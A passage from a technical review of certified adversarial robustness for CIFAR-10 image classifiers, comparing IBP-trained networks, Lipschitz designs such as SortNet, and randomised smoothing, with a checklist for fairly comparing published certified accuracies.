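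Distillation does not cause these drops in accuracy. Without the IBP term in its loss, the AD-CERT student does about as well as its teacher. When Melis and colleagues removed the bounds from their copy of CC-Dist, its clean accuracy rose from 81.04% to 89.52% and its AutoAttack accuracy from 69.97% to 73.55%. CNN7 therefore has enough neurons to be accurate and resist attacks, but it loses eight or nine points of clean accuracy when training also has to make its robustness provable.

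The AD-CERT student's clean accuracy falls further below its teacher's at a larger budget. At 8/255 the gap is 19.86 points, about twice the gap at 2/255, on the same images and with the same number of parameters.

Teacher quality probably did not limit the certified accuracy of AD-CERT students. Melis and colleagues tried four teachers at 8/255, whose AutoAttack accuracy ranged from 35.93% to 42.55%, and the students' certified accuracy stayed between 35.21% and 35.84%.

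De Palma also tested PreActResNet18, an 18-layer network with shortcut connections. It has fewer parameters than CNN7 but reached higher clean accuracy under adversarial training on TinyImageNet (50.90% against 47.18%). Yet using it as the teacher lowered the CNN7 student's certified accuracy from 27.40% to 26.09%. This teacher trained for only 30 epochs, while the CNN7 teacher trained for 100, so longer training might change the result.

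PreActResNet18 also did poorly as a student, reaching 74.01% clean accuracy with CC-Dist on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 7.54 points less than CNN7. CROWN certified 53.63% of images, but De Palma's complete verifier does not support this network, so its full certified accuracy is unknown. An architecture that does well in adversarial training can evidently be a poor choice when its robustness must also be certified.

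These results suggest that requiring provable robustness lowers accuracy more than a lack of parameters does. A student's certified accuracy is 7 to 9 points below its teacher's AutoAttack accuracy, whereas doubling CNN7's width added only 0.3 to 1.2 points. AutoAttack may have missed perturbations that fool the teacher on some images, however, so the true gap could be somewhat smaller.

### Why a provable network may need more neurons

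CNN7 can represent an accurate and attack-resistant classifier, since the teacher is one, but it may not be able to represent one that is also easy to bound. Two networks can compute the same function and still have very different bounds, and the one with better bounds may be larger.

The small network from the section on verification is an example. For $x$ between −1 and 1, its margin is

$$m(x) = 1.5 - \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x).$$

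The true minimum is 0.5, but IBP's lower bound is −0.5. Adding a third ReLU gives

$$m(x) = 0.5 + \text{ReLU}\big(1 - \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x)\big),$$

which has exactly the same value everywhere between −1 and 1. IBP still calculates that each inner ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so the input of the new ReLU appears to lie between −1 and 1. The new ReLU replaces the negative part of that range with zero, and IBP's lower bound becomes 0.5, the true minimum.

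The third ReLU does not change the network's output on this range, because its actual input is never negative. It only removes negative values that IBP's bounds wrongly include, so a researcher who judged the network by accuracy alone would think this neuron was useless.

The extra neuron does not make IBP's bound tight on every range. For $x$ between −0.5 and 0.5, the true minimum is 1, but IBP's bound for the larger network is 0.5. A certified classifier needs tight bounds around thousands of images, so it may need many neurons that contribute little to its accuracy.

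### What theory says about the limits of bounds

With enough neurons, IBP can in principle be almost exact. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2020) proves that for any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs and any tolerance, there is a ReLU network that approximates the function and whose IBP bounds on every input box are within that tolerance of the function's true range. So if some continuous function classifies a set of images robustly with a clear margin, there is also a ReLU network that does so and can be certified with IBP.

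This theorem supports the argument for larger networks only in principle, because it doesn't guarantee that the network it describes has a practical size or that training would find it.

Other theorems show what IBP cannot do. Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved two such results in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021):

- For any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid specification over those points that interval analysis cannot prove.
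- For networks with one hidden layer and any radius $\alpha$ below 1, there is a set of points, each at least 2 apart, that no such network can classify with interval proofs for radius $\alpha$. The number of points needed is at most proportional to $1/\alpha$.

The three-point result holds for networks of any size, but the specification that can't be proved may not resemble a 2/255 ball around a photograph. The one-hidden-layer result doesn't apply to CNN7, which has six hidden layers. Neither result contradicts the 2020 theorem, which guarantees only almost exact bounds and allows several hidden layers.

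Tighter bounds than IBP have limits too. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2024), Baader, Müller and colleagues asked which functions a ReLU network can compute in such a way that a given kind of bound is exact on every input box. They considered continuous functions made of linear pieces:

- With one input, IBP cannot be exact for some convex functions, whichever ReLU network computes them. Tighter relaxations can be exact for a larger class of functions.
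- Tighter relaxations can also be exact for exponentially more of the networks that compute the same function.
- With several inputs, even the tightest relaxation that treats each ReLU separately cannot be exact for some convex functions that never decrease.

The larger of two numbers is a simple function of the last type. A network can compute it as

$$\max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

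If $x_1$ and $x_2$ both lie between 0 and 1, the true maximum of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + x_2$ is 1. The input of the ReLU lies between −1 and 1, so CROWN's upper line replaces the ReLU with $(x_1 - x_2 + 1)/2$. The whole expression becomes $(x_1 + x_2 + 1)/2$, which reaches 1.5 when both inputs are 1. The error arises because CROWN relaxes the ReLU separately from the $x_2$ outside it.

The 2024 results are one motive for attempts such as Gaussian loss smoothing to make tight relaxations usable in training.

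None of these theorems puts an upper limit on certified accuracy at 2/255. They concern exact bounds on every possible box, whereas a certificate needs only a positive lower bound on the margin around one image. The four-layer network with the highest certified accuracy in the tightness experiments had IBP boxes about 30 times too wide. The negative results also don't cover branch-and-bound, which could eventually prove or disprove robustness for every image even when the initial bounds are loose. None of the theorems gives the number of neurons that a CIFAR-10 classifier would need.

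Researchers could test the capacity argument more directly by training a teacher and a student at several widths and measuring the gap between them at each width. If provability requires extra neurons, the student should gain more from width than the teacher, and the gap should shrink. If both gain equally, the extra neurons would only be improving the classifier in general.

### Generated training data

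Too few training images can also limit certified accuracy. In that case, a larger network mostly memorises the training set, and more data should help more than extra neurons. Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues tested this in *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data* (NeurIPS 2024), using images generated by a diffusion model. The model was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set, so it added no outside photographs.

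The experiments used between 50,000 and 10 million generated images, but each epoch still contained 50,000 images, 70% generated and 30% real. All the L-infinity experiments used a budget of 8/255, so they provide only indirect evidence about 2/255. The best L-infinity results came from SortNet, which already led at 8/255.

| SortNet at 8/255, 3,000 epochs | Certified, real images only | Certified, with generated images |
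|---|---:|---:|
| With dropout | 39.72% | 41.32% |
| Without dropout | 37.44% | 41.71% |

Dropout switches off random neurons during training to limit memorisation. When SortNet was trained on real images only, removing dropout lowered certified accuracy by 2.28 points and widened the gap between training and test accuracy on clean images from 4.16 to 12.89 points. With generated images, removing dropout slightly raised certified accuracy. SortNet therefore had capacity that training on only 50,000 images did not use well. Training twice as long brought the best result to 41.78%.

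The benefit mostly levelled off after one million generated images. By contrast, Altstidl and colleagues cite earlier work on adversarial training in which two large networks gained about 2.5 points when the number of generated images rose from one million to 100 million. They suggest that the Bayes error, the error of even the best possible classifier, may limit certified accuracy. At 2/255, any such limit is probably above current certified accuracy, because the adversarially trained teachers already classify more than 72% of images correctly under AutoAttack.

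#### A puzzling result for MTL-IBP

MTL-IBP is closer to the methods that lead at 2/255, but generated data seemed to greatly reduce its certified accuracy. The table shows clean and certified accuracy at 8/255 for two training lengths with an IBP weight of 0.5. An asterisk marks a result that covers only the images the verifier finished within 24 hours.

| Generated images | 260 epochs, clean / certified | 520 epochs, clean / certified |
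|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 53.69% / 35.08% | 54.68% / 35.95% |
| 100,000 | 57.70% / 32.04% | 55.88% / 34.57% |
| 200,000 | 66.04% / 21.07%* | 57.34% / 33.05% |
| 500,000 | 79.31% / 0.34%* | 68.63% / 17.57%* |
| 1 million | no result | 79.10% / 0.54%* |
| 10 million | 94.82% / 0.00% | 95.09% / 0.00% |

Altstidl and colleagues conclude that MTL-IBP cannot benefit from generated data, but their results may have another explanation. A clean accuracy of 95% is typical of a network trained without any robustness, not one trained on IBP bounds at 8/255. Doubling both the data and the number of epochs also barely changed the results, with clean accuracies of 79.31% and 79.10%, for example.

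This pattern would appear if the code used the size of the whole dataset to decide how fast to raise the training budget. Since each epoch contained only 50,000 images, a dataset of 10 million would have kept the budget close to zero throughout training. The numbers fit this explanation well but can't confirm it. If it is correct, the experiment tested a faulty schedule, and we still don't know whether more data helps MTL-IBP at either budget.

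### Why larger L2 networks are a different case

Altstidl and colleagues did vary network size for guarantees in the L2 norm, which measures the total length of a change, $\sqrt{\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2}$, instead of the largest change to a single value. The GloroNet and LOT designs guarantee robustness in this norm by limiting how much the network's outputs can change for a given change in its input, a limit called the Lipschitz constant.

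The next table gives certified accuracy for an L2 budget of 36/255 after the longest training runs:

| Design and size | Real images only | With generated images |
|---|---:|---:|
| GloroNet, smallest | 64.14% | 66.60% |
| GloroNet, largest | 65.21% | 68.12% |
| LOT, smallest | 63.81% | 68.07% |
| LOT, largest | 64.39% | 69.05% |

The largest GloroNet is three times as deep and twice as wide as the smallest, which gives its main layers about 12 times as many weights. The increase in size added 1.07 points with real images only and 1.52 points with generated images. Generated images added between 2.46 and 4.66 points, so data mattered more than size here too.

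Each result comes from one run, and Altstidl and colleagues warn that changing the seed alone can shift certified accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point. But with generated images, certified accuracy rose with every increase in network size, for both designs and all three training lengths. Researchers have kept pursuing larger L2 networks, including LipNeXt in January 2026.

Depth is less of a problem for these networks because their bounds need not loosen from layer to layer. Suppose one layer rotates two inputs by 45 degrees and the next rotates them back, so that the pair leaves them unchanged. Neither layer changes the length of a perturbation, so the L2 bound stays exact however many such pairs are stacked. IBP multiplies the radius by $\sqrt{2}$ at each rotation, which makes its box twice as wide as it should be after one pair and 1,024 times as wide after ten.

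Verification is also much easier if the Lipschitz constant of the whole network is 1, because a perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ can then change the difference between two logits by at most $\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon$. A correct answer therefore stays correct if the margin is larger than that. Checking this takes one run of the network, with no branch-and-bound, so a larger network doesn't produce more cases to split.

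The guarantee itself covers too little for the 2/255 test. If all 3,072 values change by 2/255, the L2 length of the change is

$$\frac{2}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx \frac{111}{255},$$

about three times the L2 budget of 36/255. An L2 certificate for 36/255 covers the case where every value changes only if each changes by no more than about 0.65/255. To cover the whole 2/255 ball, the network would need a margin above 0.61 instead of 0.20. A higher score at 36/255 therefore doesn't imply a higher certified accuracy at 2/255.

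SortNet avoids this mismatch by limiting the Lipschitz constant in the L-infinity norm, and its bound doesn't loosen with depth either. However, SortNet trails the better ReLU networks at 2/255. Altstidl and colleagues did not test larger versions because computation in SortNet's fully connected layers grows with the square of their width. It is unknown whether a larger network of this kind would do better at 2/255.

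## How should results from different architectures and kinds of guarantee be compared?

A certified accuracy at 2/255 can come from a ReLU network checked by a branch-and-bound verifier, a network whose design limits how far its outputs can move, or a classifier that takes a vote over noisy copies of the image. These methods don't all give the same guarantee, and the number of parameters varies at least sevenfold. It therefore makes sense to check whether two scores measure the same thing before asking why they differ.

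### The networks behind the scores

*Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) compiles most of the older scores in the next table. We calculated the parameter counts from the layer sizes. A question mark means the comparisons that quote the score omit that detail.

| Result at 2/255 | Clean / certified (%) | Layers | Parameters | Normalisation | Extra data |
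|---|---:|---|---:|---|---|
| CAP (Wong and colleagues, 2018) | 68.28 / 53.89 | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| IBP (Gowal and colleagues, 2018) | 61.46 / 44.79 | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| CROWN-IBP (2020) | 71.52 / 53.97 | ?, not CNN7 | ? | ? | ? |
| COLT (2020) | 78.4 / 60.5 | Probably 4 | ? | ? | ? |
| Randomised smoothing (Blum and colleagues, 2020) | 78.8 / 62.6 | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| L-infinity distance net (2021) | 60.61 / 54.12 | 6, fully connected | 120.7 million | None that rescales | None |
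| SortNet (2022) | 67.72 / 56.94 | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| IBP-R on the wide CNN7 (2024) | 80.46 / 62.03 | 7 | 35.2 million | Batch | None |
| AD-CERT on CNN7 (2026) | 79.21 / 65.08 | 7 | 17.2 million | Batch | None |

CAP is an early method that trains on bounds from a convex relaxation. The question marks are there because papers often copy the accuracies of older methods into their tables without listing the networks. Kaulen and colleagues note that the CROWN-IBP result came from a different architecture than CNN7, with a longer training schedule and without the 2021 improvements by Shi and colleagues, but they don't describe that architecture. COLT's network probably has four layers, because Mao and colleagues listed its scores next to their own results for a four-layer network. COLT's certified accuracy is also slightly uncertain, since Mao and colleagues give 60.7% instead of 60.5%.

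The low score for the original IBP is also second-hand. Zhang and colleagues took it from the paper that introduced CROWN-IBP, a competing method. Three years after the original IBP, Shi and colleagues used the same kind of bounds and reached 52.85%, 8.06 points above that score.

Parameter counts are a poor guide to what a network can do when the designs differ. The distance net has seven times as many parameters as CNN7 but only 25,600 hidden neurons, about a ninth of CNN7's total. Its fully connected layers use far more weights per neuron than CNN7's convolutions. The distance net's certified accuracy is also 10.96 percentage points lower than AD-CERT's.

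### L-infinity distance nets

An ordinary neuron can amplify a change. For example, $2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5$ can move by 0.3 when each input moves by 0.1. A neuron in an L-infinity distance net instead measures how far its input is from a stored point $w$:

$$u(x) = \|x - w\|_\infty + b = \max_i |x_i - w_i| + b.$$

Suppose $w$ is (0.5, 0.6), the input is (0.2, 0.7) and $b$ is zero. The two differences are 0.3 and 0.1, so the neuron outputs 0.3. If each input moves by up to 0.1, the first difference stays between 0.2 and 0.4 and the second between 0 and 0.2. The output stays between 0.2 and 0.4, so it moves by no more than the inputs did.

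By the triangle inequality, if every input to a layer moves by at most $\varepsilon$, so does every output, whatever the layer's stored points are. The same bound carries through each later layer, so the network's logits move by at most $\varepsilon$ however many layers it has. This means the network's Lipschitz constant in the L-infinity norm is at most 1.

Certification then takes a single run of the network. In the worst case, the correct class loses $\varepsilon$ and its closest rival gains $\varepsilon$, so a correct answer is safe if

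$$m(x) > 2\varepsilon = \frac{4}{255} \approx 0.016.$$

Like an incomplete verifier, the test can fail to certify some robust images, because the two logits may not be able to move by the full amount in opposite directions at once.

#### What these networks can represent

Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer distance net can certify every image in a dataset at radius $r$ if images from different classes are always more than $2r$ apart. Their construction works as follows:

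1. Each hidden neuron stores one image and outputs the distance from the input to that image.
2. Each output neuron finds the smallest of these distances among the images of its class and returns it with a minus sign.
3. On a stored image, the correct class scores 0 and every other class scores below $-2r$, so the margin is large enough for a certificate at radius $r$.

For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues cite $r$ = 0.106, more than 13 times 2/255. A distance net with 50,000 hidden neurons could therefore certify the entire training set. They consider this a fundamental advantage over ordinary networks with IBP bounds, which cannot certify every point even in some sets of three.

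The advantage is real, but it is weak evidence about test accuracy because the theorem doesn't cover new images. The constructed network memorises the training images and gives each new image the label of its nearest neighbour among them, which is usually a crude way to classify photographs.

#### Why they are hard to train

The output of a distance neuron depends only on the input with the largest difference, so at each step the gradient normally reaches only one of its stored values. To spread the gradient, training replaces the maximum with a smoother distance,

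$$\|x - w\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |x_i - w_i|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

and raises $p$ from 8 to 1,000. For small $p$, however, a layer with $d$ inputs can amplify a change by up to $d^{1/p}$. At $p = 8$, the six layers together allow amplification by a factor of about 568. A margin that would guarantee robustness in the finished network therefore means little at the start of training.

The first training recipe used a hinge loss, which pushes each margin up to a fixed target and then stops. At the end of training for 8/255, only 1.62% of the training images had reached the target. Zhang and colleagues replaced this loss with one that begins mostly as cross-entropy, which keeps pushing the margins up. It gradually shifts to a hinge loss that ignores misclassified images. They kept the network the same and reported the median of eight runs:

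| Budget | Clean / certified, first recipe (%) | Clean / certified, new recipe (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2/255 | 60.33 / 50.94 | 60.61 / 54.12 |
| 8/255 | 56.80 / 33.30 | 54.30 / 40.06 |
| 16/255 | 55.05 / 19.28 | 48.50 / 29.04 |

Certified accuracy rose by 3.18 points at 2/255 and by 9.76 points at 16/255, with no extra neurons. Zhang and colleagues argue that distance nets don't make good use of the Lipschitz property when the budget is very small, and that they then have more trouble with optimisation and generalisation than ordinary networks. Their result at 2/255 is consistent with that, with 0.15 points more certified accuracy than CROWN-IBP from 2020 but 10.91 points less clean accuracy.

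### SortNet

SortNet, a later design from the same research group, lets a neuron use more than the single largest difference. The neuron adds a bias to each input, takes absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest and computes a weighted sum:

$$u(x) = \sum_k w_k\, s_k, \qquad s = \text{sort}\big(|x + b|\big), \qquad \sum_k |w_k| \le 1.$$

With absolute values of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3 and weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the neuron outputs 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.34. If every input moves by at most $\varepsilon$, the value at each position in the sorted list also moves by at most $\varepsilon$. The absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, so the output can't move by more than $\varepsilon$. This limit again holds through all the layers, so a margin above 4/255 certifies an image in one run, as before.

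A SortNet neuron with all its weight on the largest value is a distance neuron, so SortNet can represent everything that a distance net of the same size can. At 2/255, SortNet's published clean accuracy is 7.11 points higher than the distance net's, and its certified accuracy is 2.82 points higher. At 8/255, where distance nets already did well, the differences are only 0.54 and 0.33 points.

Melis and colleagues mark SortNet as a non-ReLU architecture and highlight the best ReLU result separately wherever SortNet has the highest score. This is good practice because readers comparing training losses can then ignore a lead that may come from the architecture.

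### Randomised smoothing

Distance nets and SortNet limit what each neuron can do. Randomised smoothing leaves the network $f$ as it is and builds a new classifier $g$ around it. To classify an image, $g$ adds random noise to it many times and picks the class that $f$ returns most often:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x + \eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Cohen and colleagues showed in 2019 how to certify such a classifier. If the winning class has probability $p$ above one half, $g$ gives the same answer for every change whose L2 length is below

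$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The reason is that altering the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is short compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the votes can't change much.

#### From an L2 radius to 2/255

The certificate limits the L2 length of a change, while the 2/255 test limits the change to each value separately. The largest change the test allows has an L2 length of $\frac{2}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.435$, so an L2 radius of at least 0.435 covers the whole L-infinity ball. To reach that radius, the winning class needs at least 95.9% of the votes with $\sigma = 0.25$ and 80.8% with $\sigma = 0.5$. More noise lowers the required share but makes the images harder to recognise. Even at $\sigma = 0.25$, the standard deviation of the noise is about 32 times the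 largest change the test allows in any pixel value.

The converted certificate also covers much more than the test requires, since it allows a single value to change by up to 0.435, about 55 times the budget, if the others stay the same. A smoothed classifier may therefore be robust at 2/255 on images where its L2 radius is too small to prove it.

The required radius grows with the square root of the number of pixel values, so smoothing suits small images and small budgets. Doubling the height and width of an image doubles the radius needed for the same budget. Zhang and colleagues cite several theoretical studies implying that smoothing can't give useful L-infinity guarantees unless the budget shrinks as images grow.

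The published scores show how quickly the advantage disappears. Zhang and colleagues list the following results next to their own:

| Budget | L2 radius needed | Smoothing, clean / certified (%) | Distance net, clean / certified (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2/255 | 0.435 | 78.8 / 62.6 (Blum and colleagues, 2020) | 60.61 / 54.12 |
| 8/255 | 1.74 | 53.0 / 24.0 (Salman and colleagues, 2019) | 54.30 / 40.06 |
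| 8/255 | 1.74 | 52.3 / 25.2 (Jeong and Shin, 2020) | 54.30 / 40.06 |

Smoothing is 8.5 points ahead in certified accuracy at 2/255 and about 15 points behind at 8/255. Its 62.6% at 2/255 was also higher than any deterministic result in the comparison. That may not be the limit for smoothing at this budget, because a different noise level, a larger network or extra training images could raise it.

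#### How the guarantee differs

Researchers can't compute $p$ exactly for a large network, so they estimate it by sampling and use a lower confidence bound. If they accept a 0.1% chance of error per image, up to ten of 10,000 certificates could be wrong on average. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if the classifier assigns all 100,000 noisy copies of an image to the same class, the lower bound on $p$ is 99.993% and the radius is about 3.8 times $\sigma$. With that many samples, a classifier with $\sigma$ below 0.114 therefore can't certify any image at 2/255.

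The certificate applies to $g$, not to the original network, which may still be easy to fool. Anyone who wants the guarantee has to predict with $g$, and each prediction takes many runs of the network. The program can only estimate which class wins the vote, so its answer can occasionally differ from the true output of $g$.

Smoothing studies often certify only a few hundred test images to save time, so their scores can be off by several percentage points. Zhang and colleagues report that certifying a test set with smoothing or COLT takes several days on one GPU, four to six orders of magnitude longer than the fastest methods.

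Smoothing's time per image grows slowly with network size because smoothing needs only the network's predictions and never splits a ReLU. A network that takes twice as long to run takes twice as long to certify. Researchers can therefore smooth deep residual networks that would be hard to verify with branch-and-bound. The networks behind smoothing scores and CNN7 scores are likely to differ in depth and size for this reason alone.

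Mao and colleagues restricted *CTBENCH* to deterministic methods, but they suspect that comparisons within the smoothing literature are just as unfair, because studies use different networks, training procedures, settings and noise distributions. A 2023 benchmark by Li and colleagues included both kinds of guarantee, but Mao and colleagues consider it outdated. Its best certified accuracy at 2/255 was 51%, while newer deterministic methods had already passed 62%.

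### An order for reading two results

The guarantee, the test images and the verifier's effort determine whether two percentages measure the same thing. Tuning, data and architecture matter for explaining a difference. Someone who starts with the architecture may end up explaining a gap that comes from the time limit, so it is better to go through the conditions in this order:

1. Check that the guarantees match in norm, budget and certainty, and that they apply to the network itself. If they don't, the scores can't be ranked, and a reader can only choose the guarantee that suits the purpose. A smoothed classifier with 62.6% and an AD-CERT network with 65.08% offer different things. One inference is still possible: an L2 certificate for 0.435 implies robustness at 2/255, with the same small chance of error, while a certificate for 2/255 doesn't imply robustness at an L2 radius of 0.435.

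2. Check that both scores cover the same test images. If one covers a subset, only a difference well above the sampling error means anything, which for 500 images is several points. Published results for each image would solve the problem, because one could then score both networks on the subset.

3. Compare the verifiers and their time limits. A network that had less effort spent on it has a certified accuracy that could still rise, though never above its accuracy under attack. The other network is therefore certain to keep its lead only if its certified accuracy is higher than that upper limit. Clean accuracies don't depend on the verifier and remain comparable.

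4. Ask how much tuning each method had, on which images, and whether the score is a single run, an average or the best of several. If the effort was unequal, one trained network may be better than another, but this doesn't show that its training method is better. A method that wins with less tuning has the stronger case. When the heavily tuned method wins by a point or less, tuning alone could explain it.

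5. Look for extra training images, whether real or generated. If only one side used them, the comparison is between two complete recipes. It can still tell a user with access to the same images which recipe to choose, but the loss function or the network can't take the credit.

6. Compare the architectures last. If everything else matches and the gap is larger than the variation between repeated runs, the architecture is probably the cause. That still doesn't single out size, since depth, width, normalisation and the type of neuron often change together. Only an experiment that varies one of them, such as the comparison of CNN7 with its wide version, can separate their effects.

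Few pairs of published results pass all six checks, but a failed check usually rules out only some conclusions.

### Example: CROWN-IBP in 2020 and 2026

CROWN-IBP had 71.52% clean and 53.97% certified accuracy in 2020. After the search by Kaulen and colleagues, one CNN7 network trained with CROWN-IBP has 76.78% clean and 59.86% certified accuracy. The gains of 5.26 and 5.89 points may not come from the change of network alone, because the search could also have contributed.

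Both results are deterministic proofs for the same budget on CIFAR-10, so they pass the first two checks. However, the 2020 result came from an incomplete verifier and the 2026 result from a complete one. Zhang and colleagues list 59.72% accuracy under a PGD attack for the 2020 network, so a complete verifier could have raised its certified accuracy by up to 5.75 points, which is nearly the whole gain from the 2020 result to the 2026 one.

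A complete verifier might well have come close to this limit. In *CTBENCH*, the CROWN-IBP network classified 57.28% of images correctly under attack, and MN-BaB certified 57.11%. The 2020 network could be less robust than its PGD score suggests, because a stronger attack might break more images. But on these figures, only 0.14 points of the gain in certified accuracy must come from something other than the verifier, although the gain in clean accuracy is not in doubt.

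Tuning is the next difference, and here an intermediate result helps. To check their code, Kaulen and colleagues also trained CROWN-IBP on CNN7 with settings from the earlier literature:

| CROWN-IBP at 2/255 | Clean | Certified | Accuracy under attack | Verifier |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Original network, 2020 | 71.52% | 53.97% | 59.72% | Incomplete |
| CNN7, settings from the literature | 67.26% | 53.97% | 57.82% | CROWN |
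| CNN7, settings from the search | 76.78% | 59.86% | Not listed | alpha-beta-CROWN |

The two identical certified accuracies may be a coincidence or a copying error, but the argument doesn't depend on them. The last two rows both use the CNN7 architecture with 17.2 million parameters, so network size can't explain the gains between them. Clean accuracy rises by 9.52 points. Certified accuracy rises by at least 2.04 points whichever verifier is used, because no verifier could certify more than 57.82% for the earlier network.

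There is also no sign in the first two rows that CNN7 itself brought the improvement. Moving from the 2020 network to CNN7, with a shorter schedule and the changes by Shi and colleagues, lowered clean accuracy by 4.26 points. The architecture and the schedule changed together, so it's impossible to say which was responsible. Better settings probably explain most of the gain in clean accuracy, and the verifier could explain most of the gain in certified accuracy.

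### Example: SortNet and tuned IBP

SortNet has 67.72% clean and 56.94% certified accuracy, while one of the IBP networks from Kaulen and colleagues has 69.18% clean and 55.99% certified accuracy. Per 10,000 images, SortNet certifies 95 more and the IBP network classifies 146 more correctly, so neither is better on both measures.

Whether SortNet looks better than IBP depends on which IBP result it is compared with. Melis and colleagues use the IBP network from *CTBENCH*, which has 67.49% clean and 55.99% certified accuracy, and SortNet beats it on both scores. Comparing SortNet with the IBP network from the later search shows a trade-off between the two scores. The two IBP networks have the same architecture and the same certified accuracy, so the different conclusions result from how the two groups trained and tuned IBP.

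Both guarantees are deterministic and cover the same budget, but the verification effort was very unequal and favoured IBP. SortNet certifies an image with one run of the network, while the verifier for the IBP network had up to 1,000 seconds per image. The IBP network from *CTBENCH* certifies only 54.22% of images with IBP's own fast bounds. At that similarly low level of computation, SortNet leads it by 2.72 points in certified accuracy and 0.23 points in clean accuracy.

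The tuning probably also favoured IBP, since its settings came from 300 trials scored on the test images. SortNet has higher certified accuracy despite both disadvantages. However, the lead is small for a comparison of one network of each kind, because IBP's certified accuracy varies noticeably between seeds. More tuning might raise SortNet's scores, but nobody has published such a search at 2/255.

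The comparison fails the last check completely because the two networks differ in their neurons, layers and certification methods. So we can't tell from it whether Lipschitz neurons are better than ReLUs, or whether either network is too small.

The choice between SortNet and IBP hardly matters to a user who cares only about clean and certified accuracy. The retuned CROWN-IBP network beats both by a wide margin, with 76.33% clean and 60.94% certified accuracy. SortNet is still attractive for a system that must certify each new image as it arrives, because it produces the certificate along with the prediction. The verifier took an average of 7.39 seconds per image for the tuned IBP networks and 27.11 seconds for the tuned CROWN-IBP networks.
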